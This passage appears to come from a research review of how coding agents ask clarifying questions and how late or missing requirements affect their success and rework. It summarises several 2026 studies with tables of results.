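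Trinh and colleagues found that agents seldom asked for missing information. Each of their 150 software tasks left out several details, usually three to five, that the agent couldn't find by searching or work out by guessing. A run counted as a success only if the final code worked, and each model had three tries.

| Model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
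|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in solved tasks exaggerates the change in agents' behaviour, because an agent needs every missing fact to succeed. If it has a 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it will ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. The share of gaps it asked about is a better guide, and even the best model didn't ask about nearly two thirds of them. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask more. Rewarding a smaller model for asking relevant questions improved both its questions and its success rate.

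*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' results often levelled off or got worse as they asked more questions, partly because the answers added irrelevant or unusable material. The researchers trained a model to prefer questions that were relevant to the task and that a user could answer. The model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

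*SWE-Clar* (2026) separates learning what the client wants from writing the code. Once the agent has finished asking questions, one copy of it answers a test on the requirements while another writes the program without seeing the test. Giving a similar test to a copy of the agent before the first edit could show what the agent had learned from reading a codebase, without giving it hints about what to look for.

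### Does it matter when the answer arrives?

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from each task and then supplied it at a chosen point in the run. The agents couldn't ask for it. On 18 versions of tasks from SWE-bench Pro, three models had these average chances of succeeding at least once in three tries. The percentages in the headings are shares of the length of a typical run with full information.

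| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Supplied from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| A constraint | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74%→68% | 81% |
| An input | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

(The arrow shows the fall from 74% when the constraint arrived at the 70% mark to 68% at the 90% mark.)

Earlier answers usually helped more, but even a late answer was better than none. This differs from the conclusion in the paper's abstract that getting information after the midpoint does more harm than never asking. That pattern appeared for some kinds of information in the other two benchmarks, which covered office work and online tool use. Late answers may do less harm in coding because an agent can rewrite its code. The samples are small, with 21 to 31 task-model combinations in each row, so the rise from 67% to 71% for a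 late goal is probably noise.

In separate office tasks where agents could ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through, when an agent that has misunderstood the goal may already have a lot of work to redo.

### Requirements that arrive after the first edit

Users often add requirements after the agent has started. In September 2026, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues published a study of how this happened in 3,553 sessions from *SWE-chat*, a collection of real sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. According to *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), a detailed account of the study, users added at least one late requirement in 18% to 22% of the sessions that started from a clean state.

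The researchers replayed each session's edits and counted how many of the agent's earlier lines disappeared in the five edits after a new requirement. The average was 57.5 lines, compared with 29.4 after similar points in the same sessions where no requirement arrived (a ratio of 1.96, 95% confidence interval 1.31 to 2.82). A stricter way of matching the comparison points lowered the ratio to 1.66, with an interval that just included 1, meaning no difference. Deleted lines are a rough measure of wasted work, because moving or reformatting code can look like deleting it.

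It is less clear whether asking earlier would have helped. The researchers classified 82% of the late requirements as preferences and only 16% as reactions to what the agent had built. *The 2× Rework Tax* concludes that users could nearly always have stated them at the start. Pipeline Mag's *Requirements After the First Edit Cost Coding Agents Double* (2026), an AI-generated article, concludes instead that users didn't yet know what they wanted. A session log shows when a user stated a preference but not when the user formed it, so the classification can't show which conclusion is right.

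The study also included an experiment on 25 tasks, in which the agent learned of an extra constraint either at the start or in a second round. Learning late added about 9 lines of rewriting in the second round, but over both rounds, one of the two models rewrote less code when the constraint came late. The final code passed 95.0% of the time when the constraint came early and 92.9% when it came late. Warning the agent that a constraint was coming, without describing it, made no measurable difference.

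So late requirements cause rewriting, but the harm to the finished code in this experiment was small. Asking at the start takes little time and can reveal constraints the user can already state. Neither reading nor asking will reveal constraints that the user recognizes only after seeing something, so a small draft that the agent can easily undo may be the quickest way to find them. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* makes a similar case for reversible actions, which let an agent gather evidence while leaving the decision open.

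An agent that knew enough for earlier requests may not know enough for a later one. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) examined 34 tasks that developers had worked on over several sessions, and found that 33 of the 40 later sessions added or changed requirements. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly requested behaviour on their first response in 77.3% of cases, but 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed at a later check. An agent therefore has to check which earlier requirements a newly requested change could break, even if it has already read all the code involved.
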